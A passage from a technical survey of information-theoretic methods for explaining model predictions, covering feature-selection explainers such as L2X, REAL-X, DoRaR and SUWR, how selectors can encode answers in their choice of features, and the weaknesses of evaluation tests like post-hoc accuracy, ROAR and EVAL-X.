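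*Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses redundant evidence. It uses an inverse version of the original method to look for the smallest region whose removal leaves the classifier without useful information. On one chest X-ray, the original method marked two severely affected lung regions, which were enough for the prediction. The inverse version marked every region of that severity and one milder region.

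They also combined maps from several layers and compared the highlighted areas with areas marked by experts. The score was the overlap divided by the total area the two covered. On a dataset of eight chest conditions, the original method scored 0.114, the inverse version 0.088 and the combined version 0.189. The inverse version scored higher than the original on a COVID-19 dataset, for example 0.245 against 0.130 for moderate severity, but its lower score on the chest conditions shows that finding all the evidence doesn't always bring a map closer to the experts' markings.

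The method's other weakness is that it measures information in an internal layer and only approximates it for pixels. Applying it to an early layer gives a sharper map, but the normal approximation is less accurate there. It overestimates the information, so the optimisation adds too much noise. In an example from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a broom that was clearly visible in a deep layer's map disappeared from the first layer's map.

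Their version, InputIBA, works on the input itself:

1. Find a mask for a deep layer with the original method.
2. Train a small generative model to find an input mask that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer.
3. Use this input mask to build a better reference distribution, and then optimise a second input mask against it.

The reference distribution lowers the information penalty for keeping pixels that the deep layer needs. For a pixel one standard deviation from its mean, with a final mask value of 0.5, the original formula gives a penalty of 0.443 nats, but InputIBA gives only 0.013 if the mask from step 2 had a value of 0.9. Because the penalty now depends on a mask fitted to the same image, InputIBA's values are not comparable with the bits in the original maps.

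InputIBA recovered the broom at full resolution. It also works on networks without a spatial layout, such as one that processes film reviews word by word. But each explanation requires 20 rounds of training for the generative model and 60 optimisation steps on top of the original ten.

### Predictions with and without a feature

A more direct approach is to remove one feature and measure how the prediction changes. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, use two measures. If $x_i$ is a feature and $x_{\setminus i}$ the rest of the input, the pointwise mutual information for class $y$ is

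$$\mathrm{PMI}(y;x_i\mid x_{\setminus i})=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_{\setminus i})}.$$

It is positive if the feature supports the class and negative if it counts against it. The information gain is the average over classes, weighted by the model's probabilities for the full input:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x_i)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_{\setminus i})}=D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_{\setminus i})\big).$$

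Suppose a model has learned the three-bit rule and receives $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$. It gives $y=1$ a probability of 0.9. Without $a$, the probability falls to 0.5, because $c$ points to the missing bit. The pointwise information of $a$ is $\log(0.9/0.5)=0.588$ nats for $y=1$ and $\log(0.1/0.5)=-1.609$ nats for $y=0$. The information gain is $0.9\times0.588-0.1\times1.609=0.368$ nats.

| Removed bit | Probability of $y=1$ without it | PMI for $y=1$ (nats) | PMI for $y=0$ (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
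|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| $b$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |

If $b$ were 1, it would agree with $a$, so removing $c$ would change nothing and $c$ would score zero. The average information gain of $c$ over all inputs is 0.184 nats (0.266 bits), which is the conditional information that $c$ adds to $a$ and $b$. A feature's average is always conditional information of this kind, so if one feature is an exact copy of another, both score zero on every input.

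This is a practical problem for images, where the surrounding pixels almost determine each pixel. Yi and colleagues therefore remove patches of 8 by 8 pixels. They give the surrounding 24 by 24 pixels to a generative network, fill the patch with several plausible samples from it, and average the classifier's predictions to calculate $p(y\mid x_{\setminus i})$.

Realistic samples change which parts of an image appear important. In a photo of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.44. Filling a patch of background with normally distributed noise lowered this to 0.16, and filling a patch of the bird lowered it to 0.19. The background looked more important only because the noisy image was unlike anything in the classifier's training data. When the generative network filled the patches instead, changing the background had little effect, and the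 map highlighted the bird.

The maps can also explain mistakes. When a classifier mistook a parachute for a balloon, the pointwise map showed the orange fabric as evidence for a balloon and the ropes as evidence against it. The method needs no training for each new classifier if a suitable generative network exists, but it has to run the classifier many times. A 224 by 224 image has 784 separate patches, so ten samples per patch would take 7,840 runs.

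### Information and causal influence

Tan objects that a feature can share information with a model's output without having any influence on it. This happens when the feature correlates with another one that the model does use. Tan's alternative is to select the subset that maximises

$$I(X_S;Y\mid X_{\bar S}),$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ is everything outside the subset. By the chain rule, this is the total information minus $I(X_{\bar S};Y)$. For a fixed subset, L2X therefore looks for the features that are most informative by themselves, while Tan's method looks for those whose removal leaves the least information behind. In the three-bit example with two features for every input, L2X's objective rates all pairs equally. Tan's prefers $a$ and $b$, because $c$ carries no information without them. The explanation then leaves out the bit that decides which of the two matters.

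The causal argument rests on information flow, which Ay and Polani proposed in 2008. It measures how much the output depends on $X_S$ when someone sets the features by intervention instead of observing them. Tan proves that, in a diagram where arrows run from the inputs to the output, information flow equals the conditional mutual information above. Panda and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, had already based a selection method on this equivalence, which they say holds under certain assumptions.

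Tan's proof assumes that forcing the other features to take some values has the same effect on $X_S$ as observing those values. This is doubtful for images. We can infer a lot about the rest of a photo from seeing a dog's ear, but painting over the ear doesn't change the other pixels.

We return to the crude model that depends only on $a$ and gives $y=a$ a probability of 0.7, and add a bit $d$ that the model ignores. This bit copies $a$, either exactly or with a 10% error rate. The table gives the values in nats.

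| Feature | Mutual information | Conditional on the other feature | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, when $d$ is a noisy copy | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.082 |
| $d$, noisy copy | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$, when $d$ is an exact copy | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 |
| $d$, exact copy | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional information correctly gives the noisy copy no credit, which is an improvement on mutual information. But when the copy is exact, $a$ gets no credit either, although $a$ is the only cause of the output. Only the intervention distinguishes $a$ from its exact copy. Tan's objective therefore only partly addresses the causal objection, and it works less well the more closely the features are correlated.

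Tan avoids MINE because training it together with a selector can be unstable or produce negative estimates. The method instead calculates entropies from a table of similarities between the $M$ examples in a batch. It scales the table so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and uses

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_{i=1}^M\lambda_i^\alpha,$$

with $\alpha=1.01$. If all the examples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If they have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is $1/M$ and the entropy is $\log_2M$ bits, the highest possible value. Multiplying the similarity tables of several variables entry by entry gives their joint entropy, and four such entropies give the conditional information. No extra network is necessary, but the computation grows with the cube of the batch size. The selector draws features with Gumbel noise, as in L2X.

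The tests covered 14 pairs of image classes with three explanation sizes each. Tan's method had the highest post-hoc accuracy in all 42 comparisons. The table shows four of them.

| Classes | Part of the image shown | Tan | INVASE | L2X | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 4 of 49 patches | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 86.6% |
| T-shirts and ankle boots | 4 of 49 patches | 91.4% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 56.1% |
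| Birds and trucks | 20% of pixels | 60.8% | 58.2% | 51.3% | 54.9% |
| Birds and trucks | 40% of pixels | 78.5% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 61.5% |

Tan's method clearly outperforms L2X on colour photos, but its lead over INVASE is often smaller than the variation between runs. That lead also depends on $\alpha$. On the digits with four patches, Tan's method tied with INVASE at $\alpha=2$ and fell behind at higher values. L2X's 94.0% is lower than the 95.8% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same two digits and number of patches, although they explained a different classifier.

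Post-hoc accuracy measures whether the selected features are enough to preserve the prediction, not whether they caused the original one. Testing the causal claim would require features that correlate with the output but have no effect on it, like $d$ in the example.

### Donsker-Varadhan critics and language models

No published method for explaining individual predictions appears to train a Donsker-Varadhan critic directly. *MINERVA* trains one, but uses it to choose a single set of features for a whole dataset. There is little reason to train the critic directly when explaining a classifier's predictions, because normalising it over the classes gives a conditional-likelihood bound that is at least as tight and more reliable with small batches.

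The closest recent use is *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), which tracks information about epistasis, the way mutations at different positions affect each other, through the layers of the protein language model ESM-2. It trains a separate critic for every combination of a layer and a chosen set of positions, using the same training procedure so that the scores are comparable. The representations have 2,560 dimensions, and the paper does not treat the scores as accurate amounts of information in nats. It also warns that a high score doesn't mean ESM-2 uses the information. The critics describe what a layer contains across many proteins, so they don't explain single predictions.

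Other information measures have been easier to apply to language models. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied the noise method to BERT, an early language model. In tests that removed words by importance, the method outperformed two competing methods on four datasets.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt by comparing the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its probability when that token is unknown. The unknown token keeps its place in the prompt but could be anything in the model's vocabulary. This score is close to the pointwise information of Yi and colleagues, with a whole response in place of a class. A language model directly provides the probability of each next token given the earlier ones, so the method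 has to use these to derive the probability of the response when a token is unknown.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead of removing tokens. One of its scores uses Fisher information, which describes how quickly a distribution changes. For a very small change, half the Fisher information times the square of the change approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The approximation can be poor for large changes. If removing a token lowered a probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the true divergence would be 0.368 nats, but the approximation would give 0.889. Even so, in tests that removed tokens, this score and a related one significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

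*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) avoids repeated removals without an information estimate. The method removes tokens from training examples and measures the effects, then learns how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The learned combination can score new text without further removals. It performed about as well as methods that remove tokens many times for each explanation, with much less computation. Using the scores to delete less important parts of the context also improved the model's answers in a question-answering task.

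## How a selector can pass on the answer through its choice of features

L2X and INVASE train the selector and the predictor together, so the selector can pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of feature. The selector can predict the answer because it receives the whole input. The predictor learns which answer each choice indicates and no longer needs the feature's value. The explanation then predicts the outcome well without showing what the outcome depends on, a fault that researchers call encoding.

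In an extreme case from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it keep only one of the 784 pixels in each image. Its predictor still classified 96.0% of the test images correctly. A single pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had already identified the digit, and the predictor could infer it from the position of the pixel the selector kept.

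### The signal in the three-bit example

In the three-bit example, $y$ matches $a$ with probability 0.9 when $c=1$, and matches $b$ with probability 0.9 when $c=0$. Suppose the selector can keep only one bit. It looks up the bit that $c$ points to. If that bit is 1, then $y=1$ is likelier and the selector keeps $a$. Otherwise it keeps $b$. The predictor learns to give $y=1$ a probability of 0.9 whenever it receives $a$ and 0.1 whenever it receives $b$, regardless of the value. Its average log probability is

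$$0.9\log 0.9+0.1\log 0.1=-0.325\text{ nats},$$

which is as good as a prediction from all three bits.

Someone who predicted from the kept bit's value alone would do much worse. For the input $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=0$, the selector keeps $a$, whose value suggests the wrong answer. Over all eight inputs, the kept bit matches $y$ 70% of the time, so the best prediction from its value scores −0.611 nats. Always showing $a$ would do equally well.

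The table compares several selectors. The last column uses the correct probabilities given the kept values and ignores what the choice itself reveals.

| What the selector keeps | Bits kept, on average | Score with a jointly trained predictor (nats) | Score from the kept values alone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 1 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| $c$ and the bit it points to | 2 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
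| $a$ if $y=1$ is likelier, otherwise $b$ | 1 | −0.325 | −0.611 |
| $a$ if $y=1$ is likelier, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | −0.325 | −0.652 |
| The bit $c$ points to, without $c$ | 1 | −0.325 | −0.441 |

INVASE's penalty on each kept feature makes the problem worse. The two-bit explanation is never the best one when the selector can encode the answer, because keeping either $a$ or nothing gives the same predictions with a quarter of the penalty.

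### How much a choice can convey

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training should be expected to produce the digit result. They show in their first lemma that the best selector keeps at most one feature for any input if the input determines the outcome exactly, there are no more classes than features, and every kept feature adds to the penalty.

The proof treats the choice of features as a code. With $D$ features, the number of different choices that keep at most $n$ of them is

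$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{D}{i}.$$

With $n=1$ there are $D+1$ possible choices, one for each feature and one for keeping nothing. If there are $K\le D$ classes, the selector can assign a different choice to each class, and the predictor can look up the class from the choice. The predictions are then perfect, so any further feature adds to the penalty without improving them.

A similar argument applies when outcomes are noisy and the predictor needs a probability for each class. The selector assigns a different choice of features to each set of probabilities. The three-bit example has only two sets, 90:10 and 10:90, so two choices are enough. A 400-word film review allows 80,201 choices of at most two words. A selector could use these choices to encode the probability of a positive verdict in steps of about 0.001 percentage points, regardless of what the words mean.

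These results describe the best possible selector, and training may not find it. Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, gives a reason to expect that it often comes close. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed features. If the kept features account for a share $v$ of the output's variance, a fixed set of them conveys

$$-\tfrac12\log_2(1-v)\text{ bits}.$$

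Conveying 1 bit requires explaining 75% of the variance, and conveying 4 bits requires explaining 99.6%. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight features out of 16, so the choice alone can convey up to 13.7 bits. Encoding the answer in that choice is often the easier way to raise the objective.

Karner tested L2X on six such models with 16 features each. After training L2X, Karner trained a new network to predict the output from the list of kept features without their values. This should be impossible if there is no encoding, because any feature can be positive or negative. But for small explanations, the list alone predicted the output about as well as the full explanation did. When all the features had equal weights, this held for explanations of up to seven features. In all six models, the strongest encoding ended once the explanation covered half of the output's variance. These results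 suggest that the risk of encoding is greatest for short explanations, though six linear models are too few to establish a general rule.

### Why the deciding feature disappears

Another lemma from Jethani and colleagues concerns control-flow features, such as $c$. Suppose the outcome follows a decision tree in which some features decide the branch, and each branch ends in a rule that uses its own set of features. If these sets all differ, then by the lemma, joint training with a penalty leaves out the features that only decide the branch.

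The proof compares two selectors. One keeps the deciding features and those in the final rule, while the other keeps only those in the final rule. The predictor can infer from the kept set which rule applies, so it predicts equally well in both cases. The second selector keeps fewer features, so it has a lower penalty and a better objective.

In the three-bit example, the smaller set is the bit that $c$ points to. If the predictor receives $a$, it can infer that $c=1$, so $c$ adds no information. In the chest-pain example, the explanation would show a heart scan or a chest X-ray, but never the troponin result that determined which of them mattered.

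The proof doesn't consider every selector. As the table shows, keeping $a$ or nothing incurs an even smaller penalty, and a selector could do equally well by keeping $c$ or nothing. The deciding feature, $c$, would then appear in the explanation, but only as an arbitrary signal. L2X has no penalty and always keeps up to $k$ features, so dropping $c$ can help only when $k$ is too small to include every relevant feature.

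### Checking L2X's theorem on two bits

Chen and colleagues state that an explainer maximises $I(X_S;Y)$ if, for each input, it keeps the features that give the shortest expected code for the model's output. A two-bit counterexample shows this is wrong. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair bits, let $y$ be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and let the explainer keep one bit.

Given either $a$ or $b$ alone, $y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected code length is 1 bit for every input. Because the two features always tie, every explainer satisfies the rule, including one that always keeps $a$. According to the theorem, that explainer is optimal, but its explanations carry no information about $y$.

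An explainer could instead keep $a$ when $y=1$ and $b$ when $y=0$. Its choice would identify $y$, so the explanation would carry 1 bit, the most possible. Always keeping $a$ is therefore not optimal. The theorem would still fail if the explanation hid which bit the value came from, because an explainer that shows a 1 whenever the input contains a 1 would still convey 0.311 bits.

An optimal explainer does not always follow the rule, as the three-bit example shows. The selector that keeps $a$ when $y=1$ is more likely and $b$ otherwise conveys 0.368 nats, which is all the information available, so it is optimal. But for the input $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=0$, it keeps $a$, with an expected code length of 1.119 nats, while the rule would keep $b$, with an expected code length of 0.441 nats.

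Karner, who uses the same two-bit case, traces the flaw in the proof to its use of the same function $p(y\mid x_S)$ for every explainer. What an explanation reveals about $y$ depends on the explainer that produced it. In the two-bit case, $p(y=1\mid a)$ is 0.5, but if the signalling explainer has kept $a$, then $y$ is certainly 1. The correct expression for the mutual information conditions on the choice $S$ as well, and it splits into two parts:

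$$I(X_S,S;Y)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(Y\mid X_S)}{p(Y)}\right]+\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(Y\mid X_S,S)}{p(Y\mid X_S)}\right].$$

The first part comes from the values of the kept features, and the second from the choice of which features to keep. For the signalling selector in the three-bit example, these parts are 0.082 and 0.286 nats, so the choice supplies more than three-quarters of the information.

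The proof works if the objective includes only the first part. But L2X's training maximises a bound on the sum, because its predictor can detect which features are missing.

### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which prevents the predictor from learning the selector's code. The predictor trains on random subsets $R$, which include each feature with probability ½ regardless of the input:

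$$\max_q\;\mathbb E\big[\log q(y\mid x_R)\big].$$

The selector trains on the subsets $S$ that it chooses, with a penalty $\lambda$ for each feature:

$$\max_{\text{selector}}\;\mathbb E\big[\log q(y\mid x_S)-\lambda|S|\big].$$

The selector's choices never change the predictor, so the two can train at the same time or the predictor can train first, with similar results. Each draw either keeps or hides a feature, so REAL-X estimates the selector's gradient with REBAR, a version of REINFORCE that uses a softened copy of each draw to reduce noise in the estimate.

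Random masks work because they are independent of the input and the outcome, so which pixels are hidden gives no information about the digit. The predictor's objective is an average over all $2^D$ subsets, and for each subset the best prediction is the true $p(y\mid x_R)$. A flexible enough predictor with enough data therefore learns the correct probabilities for every subset, including those the selector will choose later. The predictor also needs a marker for hidden features that can't be mistaken for a real value.

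In the three-bit example, this predictor gives $y=a$ a probability of 0.7 when it receives only $a$. The signalling selector then scores −0.611 nats, no better than a selector that always keeps $a$. When $a$ and $b$ differ, keeping $c$ together with the bit it points to scores −0.325 nats, while keeping that bit alone scores −0.441. REAL-X therefore keeps $c$ for these inputs if the penalty is below 0.116 nats per feature.

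In a test called EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues use the same kind of predictor to evaluate explanations from any method. They train a separate predictor on random masks, give it the features that a method selected, and measure how well it predicts the outcome. Unlike the original model in a post-hoc accuracy test, this predictor was trained on masked inputs. Retraining a predictor on the selected features would also prepare it for masked inputs, but it could learn to infer the outcome from which features were selected.

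One network may not learn the probabilities for every subset equally well. To check this, Jethani and colleagues used three artificial datasets with 11 features and trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X's area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases, was at most 0.027 lower than that of the separate models. The ranking of methods was the same, except that L2X and INVASE swapped places on one dataset. But Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X can fail to rank explanations without encoding above those with it.

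### Results on digits, switches and chest X-rays

For the digits, Jethani and colleagues gave each method the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping its accuracy within five percentage points of the 97.8% scored by a model that used the whole image. They also built BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains the predictor jointly but keeps the same gradients and the same kind of penalty.

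| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy according to EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X had the highest accuracy by its own measure, but EVAL-X measured it at barely above the 10% expected from guessing. L2X can't be compared fairly with REAL-X, because it selected only one pixel, and no method could identify ten digits from one pixel's value. BASE-X is a better guide to the effect of joint training. Its accuracy fell by 36 points when measured by EVAL-X, compared with 7 for REAL-X. For some 1s and 7s, BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none, so an almost empty image itself indicated the digit.

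This problem is less likely to affect L2X's original results on film reviews, because Chen and colleagues tested the selected words on the original model and on human readers, neither of which was trained jointly with the selector.

The artificial datasets used the same kind of switch as those of Ellinson and colleagues, so a good explanation should always include the control-flow feature, $x_{11}$. The table shows how often each method included it.

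| Rules | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product or squares | 100% | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| Product or additive | 100% | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| Squares or additive | 100% | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

The lemma implies that the joint methods with a penalty should never select $x_{11}$. Jethani and colleagues think INVASE occasionally selects it because training was incomplete, and L2X because $k$ is large enough to include it. L2X selected $x_{11}$ most often on the last dataset, where it selected five features and exactly five were relevant.

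On the first dataset, INVASE's own predictor scored 0.803 on the ROC measure, ahead of REAL-X at 0.782. Under EVAL-X, REAL-X came out ahead, 0.774 to 0.740. REAL-X's selector trains against the same kind of predictor that EVAL-X uses, which gives REAL-X an advantage. But REAL-X also came first on all three datasets when the methods were evaluated with the 2,048 separate models.

However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant features. On the first dataset, 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) repeated the test with the same rules and again found that REAL-X always selected $x_{11}$, but this time 41.9% of its selections were irrelevant. REAL-X therefore seems to select control-flow features reliably, but its explanations may be much longer than necessary.

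The medical test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A model given the full images was 78.0% accurate. L2X's own predictor reached 75.0% and BASE-X's reached 74.3%, but under EVAL-X they fell to 54.0% and 51.7%, and INVASE scored 52.3%. With 300 test images, none of these three EVAL-X scores is clearly better than chance. REAL-X did better under EVAL-X, and its selections followed the edges of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size.

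Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of the X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. The methods appeared in random order, and ties were allowed. REAL-X had a mean rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. These rankings don't depend on EVAL-X, and they show that REAL-X selected medically useful regions, although a radiologist can't tell from the regions whether a model relies on them.

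### Testing what the explanation leaves out

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) objects that a predictor is hard to train on random masks when there are many features. It also argues that REAL-X finds the features that matter to its own predictor, which may differ from those that matter to the model it is supposed to explain.

Their method, DoRaR, keeps the original model as the judge:

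1. The selector chooses a fixed number of features, and random values from the training data replace the rest, as in Hide&Seek.
2. A generative network reconstructs a complete input from this mixture, and the original model classifies the reconstruction.
3. Another generative network does the same with the features that the selector left out.
4. The selector learns to make the first classification accurate and the second inaccurate.

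The last step is the main defence against encoding. If the selector signals a digit by keeping a blank corner, nearly all of the digit remains in the part it left out. The second network can reconstruct the digit from that part, so the selector is penalised. The gap in the left-out part also shows which corner is missing, so both networks have access to any code the selector uses.

Qin and colleagues compared the method with REAL-X and with VIBI, which trains its selector and predictor jointly. They also included SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. For the digits, the table shows the accuracy from the selected patches, then from the rest of the image.

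| Method | Digits, 4 of 49 patches | Digits, 24 of 49 patches | Mouse movements, share of selections in the altered part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoRaR | 81.3%, 88.2% | 89.1%, 13.0% | 76.5% |
| REAL-X | 80.7%, 88.8% | 89.0%, 72.8% | 25.4% |
| VIBI | 72.0%, 88.0% | 89.6%, 40.1% | 0% |
| SmoothGrad | 15.1%, 90.8% | 71.3%, 82.1% | 79.2% |

With four patches, DoRaR and REAL-X perform nearly the same. With 24, they still preserve the classification equally well, but DoRaR leaves much less information in the rest of the image. DoRaR is trained to do this, so the result is only weak evidence that its explanations are more accurate. To get a low score for the rest of the image, the selector must also include redundant evidence, which a user who wants a short explanation may not need.

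The mouse test is more informative because the correct explanation is known. Qin and colleagues recorded 2,437 sequences of mouse movements from 18 people. In half of each person's sequences, they replaced 16 points with straight horizontal or vertical segments. A classifier learned to recognise the altered sequences with 99.78% accuracy, and those 16 points were the only difference it could use. VIBI's own predictor was 97% accurate, yet none of VIBI's selections fell in the altered part, which is as clear a case of encoding as the single pixel. REAL-X's selections mostly missed it too. DoRaR did far better, but SmoothGrad, which has no selector to train, did slightly better still.

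### Choosing features without looking ahead

DoRaR makes encoding less rewarding, but the selector still receives the whole input before choosing features, so its choice can encode the answer. Oosterhuis and colleagues remove that possibility. They prove that a choice reveals nothing beyond the values of the selected features exactly when its probability depends only on those values, so changing a hidden feature must not change that probability.

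Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets this condition by revealing features in steps. At each step the selector uses only the features already revealed to decide whether to stop or reveal more. It can't hide a feature again once it has revealed it, so the values of features that stay hidden never influence the choice.

In the three-bit example, SUWR can always reveal $c$ first, then $a$ if $c=1$ or $b$ if $c=0$. The two revealed bits score −0.325 nats, and the choice adds no information beyond their values. If the limit is one bit, the selector has to choose it without using any feature values. Always revealing $a$ then scores −0.611 nats, and no other choice does better. The same holds for every method without encoding when all combinations of feature values can occur, so a higher score from one bit is evidence of encoding.

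Oosterhuis and colleagues tested this reasoning with ten binary features and an outcome calculated from products of pairs of features. With all 1,024 inputs available, they could approximate the lowest error possible without encoding, for each number of kept features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all had errors below that limit, so all three must have encoded information in their choices. SUWR's errors did not fall below it. In Karner's linear models, too, training the predictor first on random masks did not significantly reduce encoding, and the reasons remain unclear.

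On the product-or-squares dataset, SUWR always selected $x_{11}$, and 20.0% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 41.9% for REAL-X. Its predictor also scored higher on the ROC measure, at 0.810 against 0.748. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that encoding gives a selector more ways to overfit, which would explain why removing it improved predictions on new data. However, SUWR is slower than L2X because its selector runs once per step, whereas L2X chooses all its features in a single pass. For images, SUWR can reduce the number of steps by revealing a patch of nine pixels at a time.

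## Testing whether an explanation can be trusted

A selector that encodes the answer can get a high score from a predictor trained alongside it, so explanations need a different test. Post-hoc accuracy scores them with the original model, ROAR and FRESH train a new model on altered inputs, and EVAL-X uses a separate predictor trained on random masks. All four miss some explanations that encode the answer. STRIPE-X, the newest test, adds a penalty that measures encoding directly, but it relies on two learned models that can be wrong.

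### Running the original model on masked inputs

The easiest test to run is post-hoc accuracy, which measures how often the original model makes the same prediction from the selected features alone. An explanation that signals the digit only by which blank pixel it selects would usually fail, because the original model never learned that code. However, masked inputs are unlike the model's training data, so its output may depend more on the mask than on the remaining features.

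Suppose a model has learned the three-bit rule with bits coded as 0 and 1, and the test sets hidden bits to 0. If all three bits are hidden, the model receives $a=b=c=0$ and predicts $y=0$. A selector can therefore hide all three bits whenever the model predicts 0. When the model predicts 1, the selector keeps the bit that $c$ points to, and also keeps $c$ if $c=1$. Post-hoc accuracy is then 100%, although half of the explanations are empty.

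Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much masking itself lowers a classifier's accuracy. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

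Tests of text explanations often use the model's confidence instead of its predicted class. If $\hat y$ is the class predicted from the full text $x$, $f$ is the model's probability for it, and $e$ contains the selected words, two common scores are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{sufficiency} &= f(\hat y\mid e)-f(\hat y\mid x),\\ \text{comprehensiveness} &= f(\hat y\mid x)-f(\hat y\mid x\setminus e),\end{aligned}$$

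where $x\setminus e$ is the text without the selected words. The sum of the two scores can't exceed 1.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised both scores without improving any explanation. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was an original, a set of selected words, or a text with those words removed. Their program returned the model's usual output for originals, full confidence in the predicted class for selected words, and zero confidence in that class for the remaining words. Predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stayed the same. The table gives the sum of the two scores when the explanation is the top 10% of words.

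| Explanation method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | Yes/no questions, before | Yes/no questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

After the manipulation, random words scored higher than any genuine method had before it. This shows that the scores depend on how the model treats fragments of text, which can change without affecting what the model does in normal use. The trick requires the model's owner to cheat, so it doesn't show that the scores are this misleading for an ordinary model.

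### Retraining on what is removed or kept

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem of unfamiliar inputs is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better ranking.

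The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

On three sets of photos, the basic gradient methods did no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy gradient maps, clearly beat it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one the explanations describe. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may also not drop until all of them are removed.

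Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another weakness in ROAR, described in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred the importance maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses neither the image nor the model, so it can't add information about how the model works. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple filter improved it in 74.

The likely reason is that removing the pixels marked by a blurred map deletes whole regions, while removing those marked by a sharp map leaves scattered pixels from which a new classifier can still recognise the object. On bird photos, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained classifier 71.0% accurate, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left it only 28.2% accurate. Neither choice of pixels depends on the model, so a difference in ROAR scores may reflect the shape of the marked area.

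ROAR also misses a common form of encoding. In the three-bit example, one selector keeps $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ otherwise. The rest of the input is $c$ and the bit that doesn't matter, which together carry no information about $y$. ROAR therefore gives this explanation the best possible score, the same as it gives an explanation that also shows $c$.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH, a method that retrains on the kept features instead. One model scores the words of a text, a simple rule keeps the top 10% to 30%, and a new classifier trains only on those words. The kept words are a faithful explanation of the new classifier in the sense that it receives no other input. This guarantee doesn't cover the first model, which reads the whole text to score the words.

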